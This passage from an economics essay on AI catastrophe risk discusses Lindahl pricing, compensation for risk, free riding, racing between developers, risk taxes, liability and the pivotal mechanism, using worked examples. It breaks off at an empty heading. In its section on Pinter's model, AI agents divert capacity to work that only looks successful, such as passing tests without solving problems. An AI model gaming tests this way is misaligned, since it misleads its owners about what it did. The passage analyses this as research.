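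A charge that rises from year to year would solve the developer's problem. Suppose the charge always equals the total compensation the three would need for the next year of AI if their incomes grew in proportion. It starts at $17,000 and reaches $89,600 after 15 years. By then the developer owes about $657,000 a year out of the $696,000 that AI has added, which leaves a small profit, and going further would cost more than it brought in. But to set such a charge, the government needs to know everyone's valuations at every level of risk, and with that knowledge it could simply limit AI use to 15 years.

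*Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities* (Starrett, 1972) points out that the victims' side of a market for harm can also prevent it from reaching an equilibrium. Suppose a laundry next to a factory earns $50,000 a year, and each tonne of soot costs it $1,000. After 50 tonnes it closes, and more soot does it no further harm. If the factory had to buy permission at a fixed price per tonne, the laundry would do best to close and sell permission for unlimited soot. No factory would buy that much, so no positive price could balance supply and demand. *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution* (Crone, 1983) gives an example in which pollution victims can also trade permits. The market has more than one possible equilibrium, the result depends on how many permits the government issues, and the level of pollution may not be the best one.

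The harm to people facing a risk of death is limited, as it is for the laundry, but they cannot spend the payment if they die. As p approaches 1, expected utility approaches zero however large the payment, so nobody would sell permission for certain death. With the utility functions in this example, people's preferences over risk and consumption are convex. Somebody with a perfect bunker would be more like the laundry, because they could sell their consent to any level of risk and then shelter in the bunker.

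Bergstrom doubts that bargaining would lead to Lindahl prices, even if preferences and output are well-behaved. Only Flora can sell a developer consent to endanger her, so the developer cannot turn to a cheaper seller as it could when buying bread. In theory, each person's exposure is a separate commodity over which that person has a monopoly. A larger population adds more commodities, so it does not make the market more competitive.

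Markets are better at dividing up a fixed amount of pollution. Bergstrom shows that once an authority has set the total, polluters can trade permits among themselves, and those who gain most from polluting will end up with them. A government could limit the total catastrophe risk from AI in the same way and let developers trade permits for shares of it. The developers who produce the most output per unit of risk would buy permits from the others. This requires measuring each developer's contribution to the risk and adding the contributions up, which nobody can yet do with any precision.

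### Lindahl prices without money

Cookson and colleagues study whether Lindahl prices can make collective decisions fair when the decisions impose harm and no one is paid. In their model, a group has to choose among several harmful options, such as sites for a landfill, and may choose by lottery. Each of n people has a cost and a notional price for every option. Each person must take on burdens worth at least 1/n at their own prices, and wants to do so at the lowest cost to themselves. Everyone's prices for an option must add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 if the lottery might select it. A lottery that meets all these conditions is a Lindahl equilibrium.

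Their main theorem applies when costs are linear, meaning that a person's cost from a lottery is the probability-weighted average of their costs from the options. In that case, a lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium if and only if it is "proportionally fair". A lottery is proportionally fair if, for every alternative, the ratio of a person's cost under the alternative to their cost under the lottery averages at least 1 over everybody.

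With public goods and linear utilities, proportional fairness protects groups in proportion to their size. With bads, it can instead make a project more likely the more people it endangers. Suppose a society has to choose between two AI projects, one that endangers 100 people and one that endangers a single other person to the same degree. In the only Lindahl equilibrium where everybody faces some danger, Cookson and colleagues' formula gives the first project a probability of 100/101, because everyone has to bear an equal share of the notional burden and the first project accounts for 100 of the 101 shares.

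Cookson and colleagues find that such results do not occur if, for each person, there is an option that harms only that person. Household chores meet this condition, because any one person could do them all. Extinction is nearly the opposite case, because it harms everyone. For cases that don't meet the condition, they suggest measuring how much better each option is for a person than that person's worst option, and maximising the product of these gains. The dangerous project's probability then falls to 1/101, which is much more sensible.

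The theorem does not cover payments for AI risk, because its model has no money and people's valuations change as they get richer. It also assumes that every option harms somebody, which leaves no safe option for comparison. It is better suited to choosing between AI projects that endanger different people than to deciding how much AI to use. For the latter decision, it is only a warning that a procedure called "Lindahl" is not necessarily fair.

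### Who holds the right

A Lindahl equilibrium for risk pays Flora the most if everyone starts with a right to safety. If others start with a right to use AI, Flora has to pay them to stop, and she pays the most because she is the richest and most cautious of the three. Lindahl prices can therefore favour or burden the rich, depending on which right people start with.

The assignment of rights also affects the efficient level of risk. If Flora has a right to be no worse off than she was without AI, the efficient plan is to run the AI for 12 years with full compensation, at a total risk of 11%. If the majority instead has the right to run the AI for the 40 years that Emil prefers, Flora could still pay the other two to stop sooner. The efficient bargain that leaves them just as well off as under the 40-year plan stops the AI after about 22 years, at a total risk of 20%. Flora gives up about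 $224,000 of her yearly income of nearly $1.3 million.

The right matters even more to very poor people, who have almost nothing to buy safety with. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the choice of starting point would matter even if everyone had the same income.

Bergstrom discusses the same question for pollution. If a government gives each polluter enough tickets for its current emissions, trading benefits some polluters and need not harm anyone. But this appears to reward the worst offenders, who may never have had a right to pollute. If the government gives the tickets to the public instead, it may take money from investors who bought shares in good faith, at prices based on the old rules continuing. Bergstrom therefore suggests that when views of environmental rights change, the gains and losses should follow a regular, predictable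 pattern. Bergstrom also credits Harold Barnett with observing that a firm can gain from receiving formal rights even if they allow less pollution than before, since it can sell them and has less reason to fear further restrictions.

With AI, allocating permits by current practice would give the most permits to developers who already take the largest risks, and developers who expected such a scheme would have a reason to take more risk before it began. The case for protecting investors is also weaker if they bought shares after the companies had warned about catastrophe. But if a right to safety for everyone let each person refuse at any price, one person could block AI for all the rest. A workable version would have to give people a claim to compensation instead of a veto, and someone other than the recipients would have to decide how much compensation is enough.

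### How people respond to payment

Lindahl prices rest on the assumption that people are more willing to bear a risk when offered payment. The best-known evidence against this comes from Switzerland in the 1990s, where the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied whether residents would accept a nuclear waste site near their community. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in a survey of 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept the site without payment, but only 24.6% when the question included compensation. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers ranged from $2,175 to $8,700 per person, and the amount did not affect acceptance.

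Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the fall by "motivation crowding-out". Some residents would accept the site because the country needs one somewhere, and an offer of money weakens this sense of duty. The philosopher Michael Sandel interprets the result similarly. According to Common Cause Foundation's *Michael Sandel on “the corrosive effect of money”*, he thinks the offer turned a civic question into a financial one. A resident willing to sacrifice some safety for the country may not be willing to do so for $2,175.

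Residents may instead take the offer as a sign that the site is more dangerous than they thought, see it as a bribe, or refuse it in the hope of a better one. If they are bargaining, the offer is too low. If they are learning about the danger, the payment changes how large they think the risk is, not their attitude to it. Crowding-out is the most serious problem for the theory of Lindahl prices, because it makes a person's MRS depend on whether anyone offers to pay it.

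A larger experiment in Germany casts some doubt on crowding-out. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked roughly 6,600 household heads how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on new power lines in their neighbourhood. They randomly offered each person either nothing, €100, €250 or €500 a year for their own household, or the same amount per household for the community to spend on nature conservation. Support was 66.8% with no offer, 65.5% with payments to the community and 62.6% with payments to households. Among people offered money for their own household, support was lowest at €250 (61.4%) and was 64.4% at €500.

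The fall of about four percentage points is far smaller than the Swiss one, and when Simora and colleagues leave out city residents, who are unlikely to get a power line nearby, none of the payments has a statistically significant effect. They also asked people who voted against the line why. Only 10% said the compensation was too low, while 37% had taken the offer as a bad sign and 54% cared more about an unspoilt landscape than about money. These answers fit the idea that people take an offer as a sign of danger at least as well as they fit crowding-out. The experiment does not support the idea that payments of this size win people over.

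Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevada residents about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Here too, offering a yearly payment did not significantly reduce opposition. People's views depended more on how serious they thought the risk was to future generations, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that strict federal standards and local control over the repository would do more to win acceptance.

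More recent evidence is less discouraging. In a Swiss survey reported in February 2024, 68% of respondents in the region chosen for a permanent repository accepted it, according to The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024). Nationally, 71% approved of a reward for the region as long as it was not excessive, according to *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* by gfs.bern, the firm that conducted the survey. The body responsible for building the repository commissioned the survey, so the figures deserve some caution. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* presents the industry's payments as recognition of a service to the whole country, not as the price of the region's consent. That may avoid some of the offence, but people can approve of a payment to a region without accepting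 a risk because of it.

Control may matter more than money. The Swedish municipality of Östhammar agreed to host a nuclear waste repository on condition that residents could veto any extension. Approval of the repository is high there, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*. But Östhammar already had a nuclear power station, which the mayor considers a reason for this support, so other places may respond differently.

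In all of these cases, residents bear a local danger for the benefit of a wider public. AI risk differs in ways that could make payment work better or worse. Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so a resident can feel a duty to accept it. People are less likely to feel a duty to accept a chance of extinction for the sake of growth, so there is less civic motivation for money to crowd out. But a cheque for bearing catastrophe risk would alarm anyone who had not taken the danger seriously. The sums would also be much larger than in Germany. At a VSL of $10 million, an added risk of one percentage point implies a payment of $100,000 per person, and nobody knows how people would respond to an offer of that size.

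*Hedging the Singularity*, which AI agents wrote to a specification by the economist Andrew Chen, proposes paying households for income lost to AI, but not for the risk of death. It argues that people who cannot insure their income against AI may want to block its development even when the gains to society exceed the losses, and that government transfers could substitute for the missing insurance. Chen writes in the preface that the result about blocking AI is wrong as written, because the model includes a risk of extinction and the result holds only without that risk.

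The paper also considers wider ownership of AI companies. Shares could be a fairly natural way to make Lindahl payments, since they would pay out only if AI produced growth and people survived to spend it. But for everyone to agree on the level of risk, Flora would need 80.5% of the payments from the last year of AI and Dina only 4.5%. Giving everyone an equal stake would be simpler and probably more popular, though it would leave Dina wanting more AI and Flora wanting less.

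## Why people, firms and states acting alone run too much risk

Someone who decides alone how much catastrophe risk to take compares the gain with their own MRS, while the Samuelson rule requires comparing it with the sum of everyone's MRS. The gap between the two depends on how much of the total harm falls on the decision-maker.

Suppose Dina, Emil or Flora owns the AI and keeps all of the $20,000 that another year of it would bring. The table shows roughly how much risk each would accept at the start.

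| Who decides | Compensation needed for a 1% risk | Highest acceptable risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | $600 | 33% |
| Emil | $2,400 | 8.3% |
| Flora | $14,000 | 1.43% |
| All three, by the Samuelson rule | $17,000 | 1.18% |

Flora comes close to the efficient limit because, measured in dollars, she bears 82% of the harm. In a large society, each person bears only a tiny fraction of the harm. If every American has a VSL of $10 million, adding 0.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk costs the country $3.4 trillion, but it costs a developer with the same VSL only $10,000.

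The same gap affects spending on safety. In Jones's model, with the units corrected and a risk of 10%, the first dollar spent on safety is worth about $4.20 to Americans as a group (an approximate formula in the paper gives $3), so they should clearly spend it. But each of the 340 million gets only about a millionth of a cent's worth of safety from that dollar, so a self-interested person would keep it. Even someone who valued their own life a million times as highly as the average American does would get only about one cent's worth.

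States do better because they act for many people. Suppose the same figures hold for the whole world, so that the first dollar is worth $4.20 to humanity. A state that counts only its own citizens will spend that dollar if they account for more than about 24% of this value, or more than a third if the first dollar is worth $3. With a VSL of $10 million for Americans and $1 million for everybody else, the United States accounts for 31%. It would get $1.30 worth of safety for its first dollar, and no other country would get its money back. But if the United States produces a quarter of world output, it would stop at about 1.7% of that output, whereas the efficient amount is 15.8%. If the first dollar is worth the approximate $3, the United States would spend nothing either.

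### Voluntary contributions

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian set out the standard theory of this problem in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each person takes everyone else's contributions as given, and those who contribute give until their own MRS equals the cost of one more unit. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) work through a case with two contributors, whose MRSs add up to 2, although the Samuelson rule requires 1. With a hundred contributors, the MRSs would add up to at least 100.

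In one example, two people have $100 each and can pay into a safety fund. Each wants to maximise the logarithm of what they keep plus the logarithm of the fund. The efficient contribution is $50 each, but acting alone they give $33 each, which makes a fund of $67 (rounded to the nearest dollar). If $20 moves from one to the other, the person with $120 gives $53, the person with $80 gives $13, and the fund is unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that this "neutrality" holds for any transfer between contributors that leaves them all contributing.

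A small safety tax fails for the same reason. If the government takes $20 from each person and puts it in the fund, each cuts their gift by $20. The tax adds to the fund only once it exceeds $33 and voluntary giving has stopped. A tax of $50 gives the efficient result. Inequality can make the fund larger. If one person has $150 and the other $50, the richer gives $75 and the poorer nothing.

Large groups depend on a few rich donors. In the example, each donor keeps exactly as much money as the fund contains, so anyone with less than that gives nothing. As the population grows, so does the fund, and more people give nothing. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, shows that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero. Andreoni took this prediction as evidence against the model, because people don't behave that way. In a later paper, Andreoni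 gave National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as examples that the theory is unlikely to describe. People also give for other reasons, such as the satisfaction of giving.

One of those reasons may apply to AI companies. Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, studies people who give partly to make up for harm they cause, as when air passengers pay to offset their emissions. Their average donation does not fall to zero as the economy grows large. An AI developer might likewise fund safety research to make up for the danger its own work creates, but this motive does not ensure that it funds the efficient amount.

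People who give nothing can sometimes gain by paying someone who gives. Suppose one donor puts half of any extra income into the fund, and ten other people give nothing. If each of the ten hands the donor $1, the fund grows by $5, and each of them gains as long as a dollar in the fund is worth more than 20 cents to them. But they have to act together, since a single person who paid $1 would add only 50 cents to the fund. Faias and colleagues also describe a result in which two contributors who subsidise each other's gifts at the right rates reach a Lindahl equilibrium.

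### How separate efforts combine

In these examples, a dollar of safety does the same good whoever pays for it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good may instead depend on the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that floods at its lowest point, or on the largest, as with a search for a vaccine.

Free riding depends heavily on how states' efforts combine. Suppose that ten states can each make an effort that costs $1 billion. If efforts add up and each one is worth $300 million to every state, then each is worth $3 billion in total, but no state will pay for it. If safety depends on the weakest link, the efforts do no good unless all ten states make them, at a total cost of $10 billion. This is efficient only if the resulting safety is worth more than $1 billion to each state, in which case each state is willing to do its part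 as long as the others do theirs.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, proves that when safety depends on the least careful party (the weakest-link case), any number of identical parties can reach the efficient level of care. They may also get stuck at a lower level because each does little when the others do little. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that participants free rode least when the outcome depended on the lowest contribution and most when it depended on the highest, as theory predicts.

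Suppose one AI developer creates a 1% risk of catastrophe and another, independently, creates a 5% risk, for a total of 5.95%. If the first developer eliminates its risk, the total falls to 5%, even if the second does nothing. If the second instead halves its risk, the total falls to about 3.5%. Their efforts come close to adding up, so each can free ride on the other. Although one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, AI is better described as a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the least careful developer, only when that developer is so reckless that the others' care hardly matters. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses cases between these two, in which small contributions count for more than large ones but every contribution counts.

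Research on controlling AI is closer to the best-effort case, as Wulfsohn argued. But developers would still have to adopt the results, and their separate decisions add up much as their risks do. For most purposes, then, AI safety resembles the case where efforts add up, in which free riding is a serious problem.

When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the wrong party may also do the work. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all of it. Suppose a government values a unit of safety at $10 million and can produce it for $4 million, while a developer values it at $2 million and can produce it for $1 million. The government has the higher ratio, so it does all the work, although the developer could do it for a quarter of the cost. Varian also shows that total effort is the same or lower when one party moves first. A state that publicly rules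 out spending on safety may be able to leave the job to another state that values safety less.

### What developers have to lose

AI developers would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also have the most to lose financially, since their companies' shares would be worthless.

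The risk to their own lives gives founders a reason to take care. If a founder values their own life at $100 billion, another 0.1 percentage points of risk costs them $100 million, so they would not accept it for a smaller profit. But a founder who expects to gain $1 billion would accept it, even though it costs Americans $3.4 trillion, about 34,000 times what it costs the founder. A self-interested founder would choose the efficient level of risk only if they bore all of the harm or received a share of the gain as small as their share of the harm.

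Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an accident that turns the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. One company's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but competitors would bear most of the losses, so each company is tempted to take too little care. The paper argues that mandatory insurance could therefore raise the industry's profits as well as public welfare.

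Competition may help in some cases. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), several firms build on one provider's AI model and invest more in safety because they compete partly on it. If the provider spends more on safety, the firms spend less, but total investment does not fall. Competition also cuts the firms' profits, which leaves them less to invest. Competition is likely to work best for kinds of safety that customers pay for, such as protection of their data, but hardly anyone will pay more for an AI service because it slightly lowers the risk to everybody else.

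### Racing to deploy first

A developer may ignore even its own death if it expects a rival to take the same risk anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two developers race for a prize worth V. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost I and, with probability π, has a safe AI and wins the prize. Otherwise both lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

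first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The loss (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first pays whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. For example, if π = 0.9 and I = $10 billion, going first pays when V exceeds about $11.1 billion, even if D is $1 trillion.

| Who decides | Expected loss counted | Smallest prize worth deploying for |
|---|---|---|
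| A developer who expects the rival to deploy | none | $11 billion |
| A developer who counts its own loss | $100 billion | $122 billion |
| A planner who counts both developers' losses | $200 billion | $233 billion |

The developer in the middle row ignores the race and counts its own ruin in full, but still deploys too early. It would deploy for a prize of $150 billion, even though the two developers together expect to lose. A planner who also counted the public's losses would require a far larger prize before deploying.

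A developer's confidence that its AI is safer than its rival's can make the race worse. Suppose a developer thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 85% chance. Going first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by $50 billion, which is more than the investment cost, so it would deploy even an AI that earned nothing. This reason to go first gets stronger as the danger grows. The paper attributes similar reasoning to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A developer that is right about both its own safety and its rival's intentions reduces the risk by going first, but at most one of two rivals can be the safer one.

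The claim that the size of the catastrophe has no effect holds only if each developer expects its rival to deploy. With a prize of $50 billion, going first has an expected payoff of −$65 billion and going second −$100 billion. If both wait, neither loses anything, so each would prefer to wait if it trusted the other to do the same. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025, in a model where restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. *Strategic Preemption* replies that its model describes a race already under way. Which model fits better depends on what developers believe about each other, so a way to check on rivals could matter a great deal. Monitoring works best while neither side is close to success, because a developer that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe AI.

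Sharing the prize reduces the pressure. In the example, developers would wait for the planner's threshold if the runner-up received about 48% of the prize. The paper suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to share the profits of a successful AI.

### Investors who take the risk as given

Too much risk can arise without a race between two large developers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy of many small firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents use some of it for the owners' work and divert the rest to work that only looks successful, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity they divert in total, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. People survive this disaster, so it is not the catastrophe risk considered so far. Owners know how their own agents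 will behave and allow for the chance of a disaster when they invest. But each firm is too small to change that chance noticeably, so every firm takes it as given.

In the one-sector version, firms usually install too much AI because they ignore the danger it adds and two ways it encourages agents to divert more. Expansion raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable. It also raises the chance of disaster, which lowers expected profits but not the agents' test scores. In Pinter's numerical example, the best amount of capacity is 14% below what the market installs.

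With two sectors, the market may invest too little in one of them. Suppose software and consumer devices are both needed for a final product, and agents divert 61% of the capacity in software but only 0.25% in devices. Installing more AI in the device sector increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then return to useful work, and total diversion falls. Investors in devices don't count this benefit. But about 94% of the welfare gain comes from the effect on prices, with common risk held fixed, so the example gives little reason to think markets are too cautious about disaster. The result also disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

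In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in the software sector raises welfare, while the same charge in the devices sector lowers it. Charging both sectors equally raises welfare in this example and in all 27 variants Pinter tried. Shifting some of firms' spending from capacity to checking what their agents do also raises welfare under fairly general conditions. More checking without a cut in capacity may not raise welfare, because it increases production and wages, and higher wages encourage diversion.

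### A tax on risk

The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Since a developer already counts its own MRS, the tax per unit of risk should equal the sum of everyone else's. For each one-in-a-million increase in catastrophe risk, that is about $3.4 billion for Americans alone, or about $11 billion for the whole world, using a lower VSL for other countries. At the worldwide rate, a product with a one-off benefit of $20 billion would be worth releasing only if it added less than about 2 in a million to the risk. Like the Lindahl charge on a developer, the tax would have to rise with the amount of AI use.

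Unlike Lindahl payments, the tax does not have to go to the people it protects, and the government needs to know only the sum of their valuations. But, as with permits, the government also has to measure each developer's contribution to the risk. Jones asks whether governments should instead tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the money on safety research. Chips are easy to count, but the tax would be the same whether they ran a dangerous experiment or a weather forecast. It would reduce computing without giving anyone a reason to make it safer. A lower tax for developers with independently verified safety measures would be better, if inspectors could judge those measures reliably.

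Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that taxes on AI can fund both compensation for people who bear its costs and government oversight. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax laws by a simple majority. But Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move to countries with lower taxes. This is a particular problem for catastrophe risk because a country remains exposed to a dangerous AI project it drives out, unlike a town that at least gets clean air after driving out a polluting factory. If two developers are racing, taxing only one may simply let the other go first.

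### When nobody is left to sue

Liability law can work like a tax without anyone measuring the risk beforehand. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it will take as much care as if the harm were its own. Varian shows that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply should compensate everyone else in full if one happens. This rule can fail when safety depends on the weakest link, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful themselves. A negligence rule works better in that case. The court sets a standard of care, and only those who fall short of it must pay.

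Neither rule can deter a company from risking extinction, because no court, plaintiff or defendant would survive. The company's expected payment is zero, however large the damages, and an insurer could not pay either. Liability is also a weak deterrent to disasters that people survive, because a company can lose no more than it owns. At a VSL of $10 million, a disaster that killed one million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, more than any company could pay.

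The payment therefore has to come before any catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption* proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian or issue catastrophe bonds, and lose the money if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The paper calculates that the liability should be 2D, the total loss to both developers, which is $2 trillion in the example. According to the paper, nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment.

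The deposit could be much smaller than 2D. That figure applies if the developer pays only when the AI turns out to be unsafe, a 10% chance in the example. Under the proposed rule, a developer without a certificate loses the money for certain, so the deposit has to match only the expected harm of $200 billion. Including harm to the public makes the deposit much larger again. A 0.01% risk of killing every American has an expected cost of $340 billion, which a very large company might be able to post. For a 1% risk, the expected cost is $34 trillion, and the requirement would amount to a ban on deploying AI without a certificate.

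## Getting people to report their risk tolerance truthfully

To apply the Samuelson rule, a government has to know the sum of everyone's MRS, and to set Lindahl prices it has to know each person's MRS separately. Samuelson did not expect a government to learn these by asking people how much compensation they would need. In a passage of the 1954 paper that Plassmann and Tideman quote, he imagines a community that has trained all its members to report their preferences honestly. Even there, a person who broke the rules could "hope to snatch some selfish benefit", which is not possible in a competitive market for private goods. A citizen who pretends not to mind catastrophe risk still gets whatever protection other people pay for, whereas a shopper can't get bread by pretending not to want it.

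### Who pays whom

Whether people exaggerate their fear or play it down depends on the payment rule. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains this with a town where a firm wants to run a polluting factory. If the firm has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, and each saves money by claiming to mind pollution less than they do. If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm has to pay them, and each gains by claiming to mind it more than they do.

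Dina, Emil and Flora would face the same temptations. Suppose an outside company has the right to run an AI with a risk of 1.25% a year and would keep the $20,000 from running it for another year. The three would have to pay the company $20,000 to stop. Avoiding the risk is worth $21,250 to them in total, so they should pay. But if each pays the amount they report, each will want to report a little less than avoiding the risk is worth to them. If all three underreport by $500, the total is only $19,750, and the AI runs when it should not.

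Now suppose the three have a right to safety and the risk is 1% a year. Together they need $17,000 in compensation, which the company can afford. If each asks for $1,100 more than they need, the total rises to $20,300, and the company gives up an AI that would have benefited everyone.

In a group of three, a liar runs a real risk of spoiling the deal. Neeman points out that this risk shrinks as the group grows, while each person still loses as much by being honest. In a large enough town, everyone therefore has a reason to lie. Removing payments that depend on people's answers doesn't help either. Dina could then claim that another year of AI was worth a million dollars to her, and Flora could claim that it would cost her ten million.

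### The pivotal mechanism

Edward Clarke published a way around this problem in 1971, and Theodore Groves independently found a closely related one in 1973. William Vickrey had described the basic idea for private goods in 1961. Tideman and Tullock wrote *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976) to explain Clarke's version more clearly. They blame its slow reception partly on an idea that most economists find counterintuitive and partly on Clarke's difficult writing style.

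Each person reports how much they would gain or lose, in money, if the group chose one option over another. The group adds up the reports and chooses the option with the higher total. It then works out, for each person, what it would have chosen without that person's report. Only a person whose report changed the decision, called "pivotal", pays a charge, which equals the net loss that the change causes everyone else.

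The table applies this to the decision on another year of AI at an annual risk of 1.25%. Amounts are in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Net gain from another year | Sum of the other two reports | Decision without this person | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | +1.25 | −2.5 | stop | 0 |
| Emil | +1 | −2.25 | stop | 0 |
| Flora | −3.5 | +2.25 | run | 2.25 |

The three reports add up to −$1,250, so the AI stops, as the Samuelson rule requires. Without Flora's report it would have run, so Flora is pivotal and pays an amount equal to the $2,250 that Dina and Emil together lose. She is still better off, because another year of AI would have cost her the equivalent of $3,500.

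Flora can't do better by lying. If she reports a loss of $3,000 or $100,000, the AI still stops and she still pays $2,250. If she reports a loss of only $2,000 to avoid the charge, the AI runs and she loses $3,500. Dina could start the AI by reporting a gain of more than $2,500, but she would then pay $2,500 for something worth $1,250 to her.

To prove this in general, let b be a person's true net gain from another year of AI, r the net gain they report, and S the sum of everyone else's reports. The AI runs if r + S is above zero.

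If S is positive, the AI would run without this person's report. They can let it run and get b, or they can report a loss large enough to stop it, in which case they pay S. Stopping it is better for them if b + S is below zero.

If S is negative, the AI stays off unless the person reports a gain large enough to start it. They get nothing if it stays off, but if they start it, they pay −S and end up with b + S. Starting it is therefore better for them if b + S is above zero.

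In both cases, the person wants the AI to run exactly when b + S is above zero. Reporting r = b produces that decision whatever S is, so no other report can leave them better off. Economists call such a report a dominant strategy. People don't have to guess what others will report or trust them to be honest.

In Groves's version, if the AI runs, each person receives a payment equal to S, the sum of everyone else's reported gains. Someone whose own gain is b therefore gets b + S in total if it runs and zero if it does not, so they want whatever is best for the group. Clarke's version subtracts an amount that depends only on what the others report, which turns most of the payments into small charges or nothing.

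### The money has to leave the group

Giving Flora's $2,250 to Dina and Emil would compensate them for losing the AI, but it would also give them a reason to lie. Suppose they split it equally, each getting $1,125. If Dina reports a gain of $2,400 instead of $1,250, the AI still stops, but Flora's charge rises to $3,400 and Dina's half rises to $1,700. Emil can do the same by reporting $2,100 instead of $1,000. If both do this, their reports outweigh Flora's, and the AI runs when it should not.

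Tideman and Tullock conclude that the group has to waste the revenue or give it to people who do not vote. They do not think this matters much in practice. With more than about 100 voters, sharing the revenue equally would hardly distort anyone's report, and usually no single vote would change the outcome, so there would be no revenue to share.

Groves's version has a larger budget problem. In *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Green and Laffont (1977) calculate that if a project goes ahead, the payments equal its total net gain multiplied by one less than the number of people. For 340 million Americans, that is about 340 million times the net gain. Taxes could recover the money if they did not affect people's reports, but Green and Laffont also consider the worst case, in which every dollar transferred is lost.

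Their remedy is to ask only a random sample of people. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the average but costs more in payments, and they show that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one simulation, with 100 million people and no prior reason to think the project good or bad, the best sample size was 1,300. Sampling suits catastrophe risk fairly well, since the Samuelson rule needs only a total, but a sampling error would affect everyone who was left out.

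Research by Green and Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz, Mark Walker and others suggests that a cleverer design would not avoid the problem altogether. *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* summarises the finding that, in most settings, a procedure meant to select fully efficient outcomes will give somebody a reason to misreport. Clarke's process falls slightly short of full efficiency because it wastes some money.

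### Losers without compensation

The pivotal mechanism leads to the right decision but doesn't compensate the people that decision hurts. At a risk of 1.1% a year, another year of AI is worth $1,340 to Dina and $1,360 to Emil, and it costs Flora $1,400. The total is positive, so the AI runs. Dina and Emil are pivotal, but they pay only $40 and $60, and Flora gets nothing. If the government promised to cover whatever loss Flora reported, she could claim $2,600 and the AI would still run.

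Tideman and Tullock accept this feature and compare it to majority rule, which also leaves losers with nothing. They say each voter is entitled only to "the consequence of one's abstention". They also admit that a town could use the process to turn somebody's house into a park, so they expect people to want constitutional limits on what the group may decide, such as a rule that any plan to take property must include reasonable compensation.

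A similar limit could work for AI if someone fixes the compensation before anyone reports. Suppose the proposal is to run the AI for another year at a risk of 1.1% and to pay Flora $1,400, half from Dina and half from Emil. Dina gains $640, Emil gains $660 and Flora breaks even. The AI runs, nobody is pivotal, and nobody pays a charge. Reporting truthfully is still everyone's best strategy, because no report can change the compensation. But whoever writes the proposal has to estimate Flora's loss in advance, and if they could do that accurately for everyone, they would not need the reports.

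### Collusion and careless answers

The proof that honesty is best applies to one person acting alone. Two people who cooperate can defeat the mechanism. If Dina and Emil each report a gain of $4,000 at a risk of 1.25%, their reports outweigh Flora's loss of $3,500 and the AI runs. Either report would be enough without the other, so neither person is pivotal and neither pays anything. Green and Laffont note that any two people can do this in a group of any size if they report large enough gains. Shareholders of the leading AI companies would be an obvious group to try it, since they expect to gain the most and already have ways to coordinate. Green and Laffont suggest that sampling would help with this too, because conspirators would have trouble finding each other.

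People also have little reason to answer carefully. In a large population, almost nobody's report changes the decision, so a person who reports a random number will almost always get the same result as if they had answered honestly. Tideman and Tullock concede that we should expect ill-informed voting, as in ordinary elections. Green and Laffont, in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, add that people may not know their own preferences precisely and may have to spend time or money to learn them. Few people have considered how much money would make up for a 1% chance of extinction, so many would give an honest answer that they would change after a week's thought.

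### When the charge is larger than the person's income

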